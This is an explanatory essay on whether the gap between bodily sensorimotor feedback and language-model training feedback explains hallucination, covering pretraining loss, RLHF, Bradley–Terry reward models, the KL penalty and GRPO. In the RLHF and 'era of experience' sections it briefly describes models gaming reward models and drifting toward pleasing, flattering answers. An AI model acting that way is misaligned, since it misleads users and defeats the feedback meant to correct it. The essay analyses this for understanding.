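# Feedback from the world and feedback from people: what bodies learn from, what language models learn from, and whether the difference explains hallucination

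## What is being compared, and why is hallucination the test?

Animals learn much of what they can do by acting and sensing what follows. A child who reaches for a cup and misses can see how far the hand went wide, and on which side. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts by predicting text that people have already written. Its makers then adjust it, using people's judgements of its answers and automatic checks. Both kinds of learning run on feedback, meaning any signal that depends on what a learner predicted or did and that changes what it does next. Researchers disagree about how much the difference between the two matters. A good part of the disagreement turns on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or that a given source does not support. (Perceptual hallucination, the human symptom of seeing or hearing things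 that are not there, is a separate matter.)

### The dispute of 2023

*Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success* (2023), an article by the journalist Craig Smith published in *IEEE Spectrum* in March 2023, set out two opposed views. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was confident that hallucination would disappear as models learned to anchor their answers in reality. He hoped to achieve this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they favour. According to a summary in the newsletter Turing Post, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not think repeated human feedback would be enough, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, also stressed how much people learn without language. When the article came out, LeCun (2023) posted "I say yes" to the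 question of whether AI systems must ultimately be grounded in reality and not merely learn from language.

Sutskever gave his reasons at more length on Smith's podcast, in Eye on A.I.'s *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*. Smith had asked a GPT model about himself. It correctly described him as a journalist and named newspapers he had worked for, but also credited him with awards he had never won. Sutskever argued that to predict text well, a network has to capture the process that produced it, which means people, their situations and the world they write about. He granted that this is the world "as seen through the lens of text", but held that models already have the knowledge of reality they need by the end of this first training. He thought they lack discipline in their output, which human feedback supplies by making an answer that makes no sense less likely each time one appears.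 On this account, the false awards are a fault in the model's output, not in what went into it. On whether a model would really learn to stop, he said "Let's find out," but he thought the chances were high.

Smith put to Sutskever LeCun's objection that most human knowledge is not linguistic, and Sutskever replied with the example of colour. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words it treats as similar have similar lists. In embeddings learned from text alone, purple lies nearer to blue than to red, and orange lies nearer to red than purple does. He said a network would learn this faster from pictures, so they are useful but not necessary.

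The example is good evidence against the claim that text carries nothing about the senses, but it is weaker support for his forecast about hallucination. A network can learn how colours resemble one another by averaging over millions of relevant sentences, but very few sentences bear on which prizes Craig Smith has won. A network could therefore learn all the colour relationships correctly and still have no way to get his prizes right.

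In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated, so his position covers more than robots. His main point was that an environment is far richer than anything language can express about it.

### The terms

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or parts of words; "unhelpful" might be split into three, "un", "help" and "ful". After "the kettle is", the model will give "boiling" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. To write, it draws one of the most likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains that the model does not always choose the most likely token, because a little randomness makes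 the prose sound more human.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model receives text such as "water boils at a hundred" and predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the token the writer actually used more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, someone writes a good answer to a question such as "how do I descale a kettle?" and the model learns to imitate it. In RLHF, people see two answers to that question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. If the raters like short answers, the answers get shorter. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead of people's preferences. For example, the model writes a program to sort a list, a computer runs it, and the reward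 depends on whether the list comes out sorted.

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system acts and senses the results, as when a robot hand grips a wet cup and senses it slipping. The word "grounding" is used in several senses. Eleven days after Smith's article appeared, LeCun argued the "yes" side of *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a public debate held in New York by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. In his slides for the debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) traced the demand for grounding to Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990 and noted that people variously ask for sensory, bodily or external grounding.

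"Grounding" has two senses. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to perception or action, as "hot" is linked, for most people, to a burnt finger. Referential grounding makes a word about a particular thing, so that "Aristotle" picks out one Greek philosopher. Nobody alive has seen or touched Aristotle, yet people talk about him and say false things about him. Referential grounding can therefore exist without sensorimotor grounding, and an argument that models lack sensorimotor grounding does not by itself establish that they lack referential grounding.

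### Two kinds of hallucination

Smith's article defined hallucinations as mistakes that sound plausible but are incorrect or nonsensical. That covers two failures which call for different remedies.

Suppose a model summarises a company report and gives the year of a merger as 2019 where the report has 2017. The summary contradicts its source, and a person or program can catch the error by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the company. Smith's question came with no source to contradict. The false awards misstated the world, and catching them takes some access to the facts, such as a list of prizewinners or Smith himself. Either kind of error can occur without the other. If the report is wrong about the merger, a faithful summary will also misstate the world, and if a summary adds a true date from elsewhere, that date is still unsupported by the source.

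LeCun's argument has little bearing on the merger date, since comparing two texts requires no contact with anything outside them. It applies to some statements about the world more than others. Fortune (2023) reported that Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in India who had spent years getting AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, told OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that a hallucinated recipe is a serious problem. A cook would discover a wrong ingredient by tasting the biryani, but a learner couldn't discover who won a Pulitzer by tasting, looking or handling. People mostly get facts of that sort from records and other people, much as language models do, so having a body would not obviously have prevented the model's mistake about Smith.

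Hallucination is still a reasonable test of the dispute, because Sutskever and LeCun made different forecasts about it and because errors can be counted. There are three questions to answer: what a body gets from acting that a language model does not get, whether people's judgements can substitute for it, and whether models hallucinate less as their feedback gets richer. The answer to one may not settle the others. Human approval might be a poor substitute for a body but still reduce false statements, if models often have the right answer available and fail to give it. A robot with excellent senses might still make up facts, such as prizes. Or the improvement might come from checking answers against facts, which Sutskever was not counting on in 2023 and LeCun was not asking for.

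### Where the main voices stood in 2025 and 2026

Silver and Sutton (2025), two specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, made the fullest case for learning from the world in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that systems which imitate people and seek their approval will reach a limit in what they can do. An expert reads an answer, or picks the better of two, before anyone has acted on it, so the reward (a single number for how good the answer was) reflects what the expert thinks will happen. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", and point out that a system which learns from it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

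They want "grounded rewards" instead, which are signals that arise in the environment after the action, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by baking a cake and reporting how it tasted. An expert's approval of the recipe on paper would not count. They treat human feedback as grounded if it judges an action after its consequences rather than before.

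Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feedback is rarely that clear-cut. The everyday signals that Silver and Sutton list as possible rewards include hunger and error rates, but also profit and "likes". A system rewarded with likes does learn from consequences, but likes give it no reason to prefer a true statement to a pleasing one. As a safeguard, they propose another network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and adjusts its choice when the user reports being satisfied or dissatisfied. This makes the system ultimately depend on human judgment again, though the user is judging results.

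Sutton took a harder line in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that predicting the next token already amounts to making a prediction and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds after the model says it. Both have a point. The error in a next-token guess counts as feedback under the definition above, since it depends on the guess and changes the learner. But the text was fixed before the model guessed, so the guess can't alter what comes next in it, whereas a child's reach changes what the child then sees.

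Patel also asked why one could not start with a language model and add learning from experience later, given that such models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a kind of computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the empirical world have to be learned. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but he thought researchers who start there get stuck there in practice. He based this last claim on his reading of the history of AI, and he called his explanation for the pattern speculation.

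He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected that language models stop learning once they are in use, because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. If a user corrects a model about a Pulitzer, it may keep to the correction for the rest of the conversation or store a note, but its weights stay the same. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. The company's declared aim, according to Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence*, is to discover knowledge and skills "without relying on human data".

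LeCun also has a new company, AMI Labs, and a more definite account of what is missing, which is a world model. At an event that Brown University (2026) reported, he explained that a world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A system can use this to plan. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, that language models would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence, and he offered a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Over that time, two optic nerves of a million fibres each, at one byte per fibre per second, carry roughly 10^14 bytes. The arithmetic is sound, but it measures how much visual data the child receives, not whether any of it resulted from the child's own actions, which is what his definition of a world model depends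 on.

Sutskever's views had shifted by then, though not towards LeCun's. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Calcalist reported that, in the same conversation, he blamed reinforcement learning for making them "a little too single-minded" and suggested that emotion gives people a running sense of how well they are doing, which models lack. This is very different from expecting better RLHF to be enough, and it points, if anywhere, to signals from inside the body more than to cameras.

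The large laboratories kept building on language models, the course Patel was defending, with pretraining on text as the base. Most leading models now also take images, search the web, run code and operate other software, so few of them are text-only. When a model runs a program it has just written and reads the error message, it receives the result of its own action. It can learn something lasting from that only if the error message feeds into its training and not just into its next reply.

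## What feedback does a body get when it acts, and what happens without it?

A person reaching for a cup gets information from several senses throughout the movement, whereas a language model running a program has to wait for an error message. The person's brain also already has a prediction to compare with the sensory information. Neuroscientists have studied this loop intensively since 1950, and they understand some parts of it much better than others.

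### Reaching for a cup

Suppose a person reaches for the cup on a table half a metre away. The brain sends a motor command to the muscles of the arm and hand, and a copy of the command to areas that process the senses. A forward model, the part of a learner that predicts the sensory results of the learner's own actions, uses the copy to predict that the hand will appear beside the cup, the elbow will straighten by a certain amount, and the fingers will touch something smooth and hard. The difference between this prediction and what the person then senses is the sensory prediction error. It has a size and a direction, such as three centimetres too far to the left. The person steers the rest of the reach to the right, and if the same error keeps occurring, later reaches start out further to the right as well.

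Some of the best human evidence for the copy and the prediction comes from speech. In *A primer on corollary discharges*, Whitford and Ford (2026) describe experiments in which volunteers repeatedly say "ah" while researchers record activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. The response is weaker when people hear their own voice as they speak than when they later listen to a recording of it. If the researchers distort the voice before it reaches the speaker's ears, the response no longer shrinks. If the brain simply turned down its hearing during speech, it would respond weakly to the distorted voice too, so the copy must carry information about how the voice ought to sound. Using recordings from inside the skull, researchers have traced the copy to the ventral premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement. They are less certain where the comparison takes place, and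 Whitford and Ford treat its link to the cerebellum as speculative.

### Telling one's own movements from the world's

The comparison also lets moving animals tell their own movement from movement in the world. People's eyes jump about three times a second, according to *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect*, and each jump sweeps the image of the room across the retina as if the room had moved. The receptors in the eye respond the same way in both cases, but people see the room stay still when only their eyes move.

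*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) recounts an explanation that the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950. They split sensory input into reafference, which the animal's own movement causes, and exafference, which the outside world causes. In their account, the brain uses a copy of the motor command, which they called the efference copy, to predict the reafference. It subtracts this prediction from the total input and treats whatever remains as coming from the world. If the eyes turn ten degrees to the right, the image shifts ten degrees to the left, as predicted, so nothing remains. Pressing gently on the side of one eyelid moves the eye without the usual command, so the brain has no prediction to subtract and the room seems to jump.

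Von Holst and Mittelstaedt used flies to test the idea that a brain predicts the feedback from its own movements and subtracts it from what it senses. A fly has a reflex that turns it to follow a moving scene, which keeps its view steady. When the fly turns left voluntarily, the scene flows to the right, but the reflex doesn't drag it back. The brain could be subtracting the flow it predicted, or it could be switching the reflex off during voluntary movement. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down, which reversed the flow it saw. Once the fly started to turn in either direction, it kept circling, which wouldn't have happened if the reflex had been off. Subtraction explains the circling, because a left turn now produces leftward flow where the brain predicts rightward flow. The two add up instead of cancelling, and the reflex drives the fly further left.

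In the same year the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a fish, covered the other, and saw similar circling. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the brain that received input from the rotated eye, but removing other regions had no effect. He coined the broader term corollary discharge for any such signal from movement to the senses. Later recordings from single nerve fibres found possible examples. In dogfish, fibres that dampen the organs that sense water flow were active when the fish swam and silent when an experimenter moved it.

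The flies kept circling even though they had feedback, a prediction and a large error. Comparing feedback with a prediction lets an animal tell the effects of its own movement from changes in the world, but to learn from the error, the animal also needs a process that changes the prediction.

Animals can use self-caused input to perceive the world, as well as subtract it. Fukutomi and Carlson focus on a family of African fish that emit electric pulses. A fish's own pulse is noise when it is detecting its neighbours' pulses, but the fish also uses that pulse to sense its surroundings, because nearby objects distort it. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* generalises the point and treats self-caused input as central to perception. A person who turns a cup over to see whether it is cracked is also using self-caused input this way.

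### The channels

A single reach for a cup of tea can involve all of the following.

| Channel | What comes back during the reach | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and hearing | The hand drifts left of the cup; a ring clinks on china | Where things are, and how far and which way an action missed |
| Touch and force | The cup is wet and starts to slip | Texture, weight, how hard to grip |
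| Joint and muscle sense | The angle of the elbow, even in the dark | Where the limbs are and how they respond to commands |
| Balance | The body tips forward as the arm extends | How to move without falling, and whether the body or the room moved |
| Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state | Thirst eases after a drink | What the body needs and which actions supply it |
| Pain and reward | A scald, or a pleasant taste | What to avoid or repeat, with little about how |
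| Other people's reactions | The owner of the cup objects | Names, customs, and whose cup it was |

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that in interoception the brain has to infer needs such as thirst or fatigue from bodily signals, much as it infers the position of a cup from light. It then acts on those needs at several levels, from sweating to going out to buy an umbrella. They also argue that interoception determines whether an outcome was good or bad for the animal. An animal's body therefore gives it a standard of success, which a robot has to get from an engineer.

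Other people's reactions start to matter very early. A baby cries, its parents try one thing after another, and, according to *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), the baby learns that its crying causes these attempts. Different kinds of feedback also support one another. Three-month-old babies cannot yet grasp well, and don't understand other people's grasping as aimed at a goal. The paper cites research in which babies of that age handled toys while wearing Velcro mittens, and afterwards recognised the same action when an experimenter wearing a similar mitten did it.

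The feedback from reaching for something has five properties. It is frequent, because each eye movement and moment of contact brings more. It has a direction, so the learner finds out what to change as well as that something went wrong. It results from the learner's own action, and a different action would have brought different feedback. It does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a wet cup can slip even if an onlooker approves of the grip. It also affects survival, since an animal that keeps misjudging branches or food will not live long.

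Few channels have all five. Pain is hard to ignore, but a scald doesn't show how to hold the cup. Food poisoning may start hours after the meal, although animals can still learn from it to avoid the food. Other people's reactions depend on opinion almost by definition, but they are the only channel in the table that carries names, dates and most of what people learn at school.

### Does acting test a model in a way that watching cannot?

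In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) base an argument about AI on this contrast between acting and passively taking in data. On prominent accounts, the brain is a generative model, a system that predicts its own input, and so are the networks behind generative AI. But an organism's model also has to capture and control the sensory consequences of action. Organisms can therefore intervene in the world and keep testing their best models, which Pezzulo and colleagues argue is essential to genuine understanding.

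Acting on something can reveal causes that observation alone can't. Someone who studies weather records will find that a barometer's needle falls before rain, but can't tell from the records alone whether the falling needle causes the rain or something else causes both. They could find out by pushing the needle down by hand and seeing whether it rains.

Predicting the next token is also a kind of test, but a language model in training cannot choose its tests or intervene in what it observes. Much scientific writing reports other people's interventions, though, so a passive learner may pick up the results second-hand. The argument in *Generating meaning* therefore needs a further premise, that second-hand results cannot provide understanding. This is a philosophical claim that no experiment on reaching establishes. Di Paolo and colleagues, including Clark, share much of that paper's outlook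 but are more cautious. They think current language models lack true understanding, but they do not claim that a system without a body could never achieve it.

Behind the argument lies a theory called active inference. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, trace it to the idea that living things have to stay within a limited range of states, as a fish has to stay in water. On this theory perception and action both reduce one quantity, variational free energy, which one can write as

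F = D[Q(x), P(x | y)] − ln P(y)

Here y is what the animal senses, x is the hidden state of the world that produced it, and Q(x) is the animal's current belief about x. The first term measures how far that belief is from the one the evidence supports, and is zero when they match. The second term is surprise, which is large when the animal's model makes the sensation improbable. The animal can lower F through perception, which changes its belief, or through action, which changes what it senses. For example, a person who feels unexpectedly hot can conclude that the heating is on, or can open a window.

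According to the theory, the brain predicts the sensations that a moved arm would produce, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true. The theory differs from the account of the reach given above because it replaces ordinary commands to the muscles with these predictions.

It is well established that animals predict the results of their movements, with evidence ranging from flies to human speech, but the idea that a single quantity governs perception, action and the regulation of the body is a theoretical proposal. Even sympathetic researchers have reservations about predictive processing, the wider family of ideas. In *Reconstructing the predictive architecture of the mind and brain*, de Lange, Schmitt and Heilbron write that it "often lacks specificity and direct empirical support".

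In *Grounded world models*, Cisek, Giovanni Pezzulo and their co-authors consider what a robot needs in order to obey a request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. Children handle breakable things before they learn the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something they already know. Robot builders often work in the reverse order, starting with a language model and adding vision and movement. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether mainly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may even arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. Kulveit had already argued in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, and that there were reasons to expect the loop to close.

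### The kittens in the carousel

If acting teaches something that exposure does not, an animal that controls its own movements should learn more than one that sees the same things but doesn't control its movements. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1963 (reviewed in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020). They reared kittens in the dark and put them, two at a time, into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely and pulled the other around through a mechanical linkage, so the passenger received equivalent visual stimulation without walking. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but the passengers gave no sign of doing so.

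To test whether kittens that ride in a carousel fail the cliff test because riding makes them generally timid or sluggish, Hein and his colleagues trained each eye separately. A kitten walked with one eye open and rode as a passenger with the other open. It later passed the cliff test using the first eye and failed using the second. General timidity or sluggishness would have affected its performance with both eyes.

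Held found something similar in adults. People who looked at their hand through a prism, which shifts the image sideways, learned to correct for the shift when they moved the hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it or when it stayed still. People wearing prisms also adapted while walking, but not while someone pushed them in a wheelchair, or even when they controlled the wheelchair themselves. So choosing where to go was not enough, and the feedback had to come from the kind of movement they were relearning.

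Several other laboratories found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. The kitten study was especially hard to reproduce. A later team suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention, so they let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth on the visual cliff, but kittens with similar exposure to light and less to interest them did not.

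The attention account might also explain the results from the one-eyed kittens, which may have looked around less when they were passengers. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another doubt, that the passengers may have seen depth well and only been unable to use what they saw to guide their movements. A test that scores where a kitten steps can't distinguish that problem from a failure to see depth.

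The evidence as a whole suggests that moving for oneself often helps an animal learn to guide its movements by sight, partly because it makes the animal attend. The toy-car results are good evidence that an animal can learn this without walking. Bermejo and colleagues add that "active" covers several things, including starting a movement, controlling it and monitoring its results. A kitten that follows a toy car with its eyes does at least some of these.

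### Perceptual hallucination when sight goes

Feedback is supposed to help people learn and also to keep an adult's picture of the world accurate. The best place to look for the second effect is in people who have lost some of their feedback.

In 1769 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet described his grandfather, who was 87, nearly blind and of sound mind. His grandfather saw faces, birds, carriages and buildings, and knew they were not there. Doctors now call this Charles Bonnet syndrome. Christoph, Boden and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients*, found it in 13 of 50 patients (26 per cent) at a German eye clinic, and cite a pooled estimate across studies of 19.7 per cent. Eight of the 13 saw animals or animal-like creatures. The images usually lasted seconds and appeared only when the patient's eyes were open. Six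 of the 13 did not realise at first that what they saw was unreal. The sample was small, and the true rate could be higher because people may keep quiet about such experiences for fear of seeming mentally ill.

According to *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, the most widely accepted explanation for the syndrome's hallucinations is that the visual cortex becomes overactive when it loses its normal input and generates images of its own. Blindfolds can also cause hallucinations in people with healthy eyes. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* cites an experiment in which 13 sighted people wore blindfolds for five days. Ten had hallucinations, which ranged from spots of light to landscapes and faces, and most started within the first day. In the five-day study reported in *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment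 of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, none of the participants without blindfolds had hallucinations. Simpler effects can appear much sooner. *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* describes a study in which sounds set off flashes or patterns in 57 per cent of sighted participants after five minutes without sight.

These results are strong evidence that sensory input limits internally generated images. They are weaker evidence about the role of action, because the people in blindfolds had lost input to only one sense and could still walk, touch things and hear the results of what they did. Also, around four in five people with poor sight don't develop the syndrome, and those who do can often discover their mistake in another way, such as by stepping towards the cat they seem to see.

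### Errors with the senses intact

People with normal senses can also perceive things that are not there. In a task described in *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, participants see a checkerboard paired with a tone that is barely audible or inaudible. On each of 360 trials, they press a button to report whether they heard the tone, holding it longer the more confident they are. Trials with no tone become more and more common. After this training, every participant confidently reported hearing some tones that had not been played. People with a history of clinically significant hallucinations did so much more often.

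Fry, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, review studies with results ranging from no effect to up to 95 per cent of participants having at least one conditioned hallucination. Some of the variation may come from what participants did in training. Those in two experiments with weak or null results did not respond to the stimuli, while those in experiments with stronger results made a judgement each time. If that comparison is right, taking an active part can strengthen a false expectation as well as a true one. Fry and colleagues also question whether all the participants really heard or saw something. In one early study, people reported more of the expected colours after learning that their jobs depended on their answers. They may have seen more of these colours, or only become more willing to report them.

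The usual explanation is that the brain combines expectation with evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. In the simplest version, what a person perceives lies between the two:

percept = w × expectation + (1 − w) × evidence

The weight w is the reliability of the expectation divided by the combined reliability of the expectation and the senses. If the two are equally reliable, w is one half. If fog cuts the reliability of sight to a quarter of what it was, w rises to 0.8, and people see mostly what they expect. On this account, w is too high in people who hallucinate. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* reports broad support for this, but conflicting results on which expectations carry the extra weight.

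Further experience can correct such errors. Fry and colleagues describe experiments in which animals learned that a tone meant sugar water was coming. The experimenter then played the tone and made them ill, with no sugar present. Afterwards they drank less sugar water, as if they had tasted it when they fell ill. In most of these experiments, the effect appeared only early in training. With more training, the animals seemed to distinguish the expected taste from a real one.

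Sometimes the prediction appears to be at fault instead. Whitford and Ford report more than a dozen studies in which people with schizophrenia, or young people at high risk of psychosis, showed less of the normal damping when they heard themselves speak. The damping that accompanies silent, inner speech is also abnormal in people with schizophrenia, especially those who hear voices. A likely explanation for the voices is that the brain fails to predict the person's own inner speech, so they experience it as coming from somebody else, even though their hearing may be normal.

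Confabulation, giving a false account without intending to deceive, is the human failure that most resembles a language model's hallucination. After a stroke, usually on the right side of the brain, some people who cannot move their left arm insist that they can. Asked to raise it, they may say that they just did, or that the arm is tired today. Neurologists call this denial anosognosia. In Anton's syndrome, people blinded by damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain insist that they can see, and will describe a doctor's tie without having seen it. Published rates for denial of paralysis vary widely because the denial often fades within days or weeks, and researchers test patients at different stages and by different standards. Denial of blindness is rare, and doctors know it mainly from reports of individual patients.

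One theory uses the loop to explain why some patients deny that they are paralysed. The patient intends to move, the forward model predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and damage prevents the brain from registering that no such feeling arrived, so the brain treats the predicted movement as real. Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because most people who go blind know they are blind, and most people with a paralysed arm know it doesn't move. Patients who deny their condition must also have lost some ability to notice that the feedback is missing.

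Healthy people are good at noticing such gaps when they concern their own arms and eyes, but bad at noticing them when they concern facts. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia can reach for cups all their life without any sensory prediction error correcting that belief. An atlas or a better-informed friend might correct it, but if their friends believe the same thing, the mistake will feel like common knowledge. They could also act on the belief by flying to Sydney and asking the way to the federal parliament, but very few people test their beliefs about geography this way.

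## What feedback does a language model get at each stage of training?

A language model starts by reading, which is also how someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will most likely learn the truth. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token of an enormous amount of text. Later, people, other models and automatic checks give it feedback on its own answers, but far less than it got in pretraining.

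### Pretraining

For each token, the training procedure turns the probability that the model gave to the writer's actual choice into a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln p(next token | text so far)

Suppose the text reads "the kettle is boiling". If the model gives "boiling" a probability of 1, the loss is zero. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The procedure adds up the losses over a stretch of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

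Like a sensory prediction error, this error has a direction as well as a size. The error for each token in the vocabulary is the probability the model gave it, minus one if the writer used that token. If the writer used "boiling", and the model gave "boiling" 0.5 and "hot" 0.2, their errors are −0.5 and +0.2, so the adjustment makes "boiling" more likely after those words and "hot" less likely. This feedback supplies the right answer every time, whereas a red cross on a pupil's work shows only that the answer was wrong.

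But, as Sutton objected, the error doesn't measure the results of the model's own output. Even if the model favoured "hot", training continues from "boiling". Hu and Shu (2023) express the difference in symbols in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*. A language model learns P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of the next word given the words before it. LeCun's kind of world model learns T(s′ | s, a), the probability of state s′ after action a in state s, whereas the language model's formula contains no action.

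A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the writer wrote, even if the writer was wrong. If a travel blog says the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that favours "Canberra" gets a higher loss. Plenty of other texts will correct that mistake, but an obscure fact may appear in only one text, and if that text is wrong, nothing else can correct the error at this stage.

Pretraining uses a large volume of text to make up for its lack of contact with the world. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the training text of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about ten trillion tokens. According to figures cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times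 less than a large language model gets.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a much smaller set of example answers written by people or a stronger model. The model still gets no feedback on anything it wrote itself.

An example answer also doesn't show which parts matter, as Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Suppose the answer to "how do I descale a kettle?" opens with "Good question!" and then recommends vinegar. The model gets a penalty for failing to predict "Good" just as it does for failing to predict "vinegar", so it learns to imitate both.

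### RLHF

RLHF gives the model feedback on its own answers. Researchers ask raters to compare answers rather than score them, because people score inconsistently (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Human judgements are also expensive, so researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually itself a language model, which can score as many answers as the training needs.

OpenAI set the pattern for training on human feedback with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers made six pairs and nine made 36.

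The reward model gives each answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a paper of 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

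Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that A wins is about 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and training pushes the two scores more than twice as hard. The reward model therefore learns from prediction errors too, but it predicts people's choices.

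The reward model's predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular score means "true" or "good enough". If a rater compares two answers that both invent a prize for Craig Smith, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it above the other.

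The language model then trains to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. In the form that *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) gives, training maximises

average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer and R is the reward, which in RLHF is the reward model's score. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a fixed reference, typically the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from π. β sets how strongly the formula penalizes that movement. If β is 0.1 and π is 20 times as likely as π_ref to give an answer that scores 1.2, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, leaving a net reward of about 0.9.

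A reward model predicts its raters' judgments imperfectly, so a language model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. The InstructGPT researchers added the penalty to limit this. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, whether or not the starting model was accurate. If the starting model confidently credited Smith with the wrong awards, the penalty mildly discourages a correction.

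The usual method of adjustment, policy gradient, is crude. The model writes a whole answer and gets one score, and the method uses that score to make every token in the answer more or less likely. If an answer names Smith's newspapers correctly and his awards incorrectly, both parts get the same score.

### AI judges, automatic checks and users

An AI system can take the human rater's place. In constitutional AI, an influential method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model uses a written list of principles to compare two answers, and its choices help train the reward model. The mathematics of training stays the same, and labels become cheap enough to collect in huge numbers. But unless the judging model can look things up, its knowledge comes from the same kind of text as the knowledge of the model it judges, so it will approve of mistakes that both picked up from the same websites.

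With a verifiable reward, a program scores the model's answers. Morris and colleagues had a model attempt mathematical word problems and gave it one point if its final answer exactly matched the answer key and zero otherwise. The model usually tries each problem several times. GRPO, a popular version of policy gradient, takes the reward for each attempt, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

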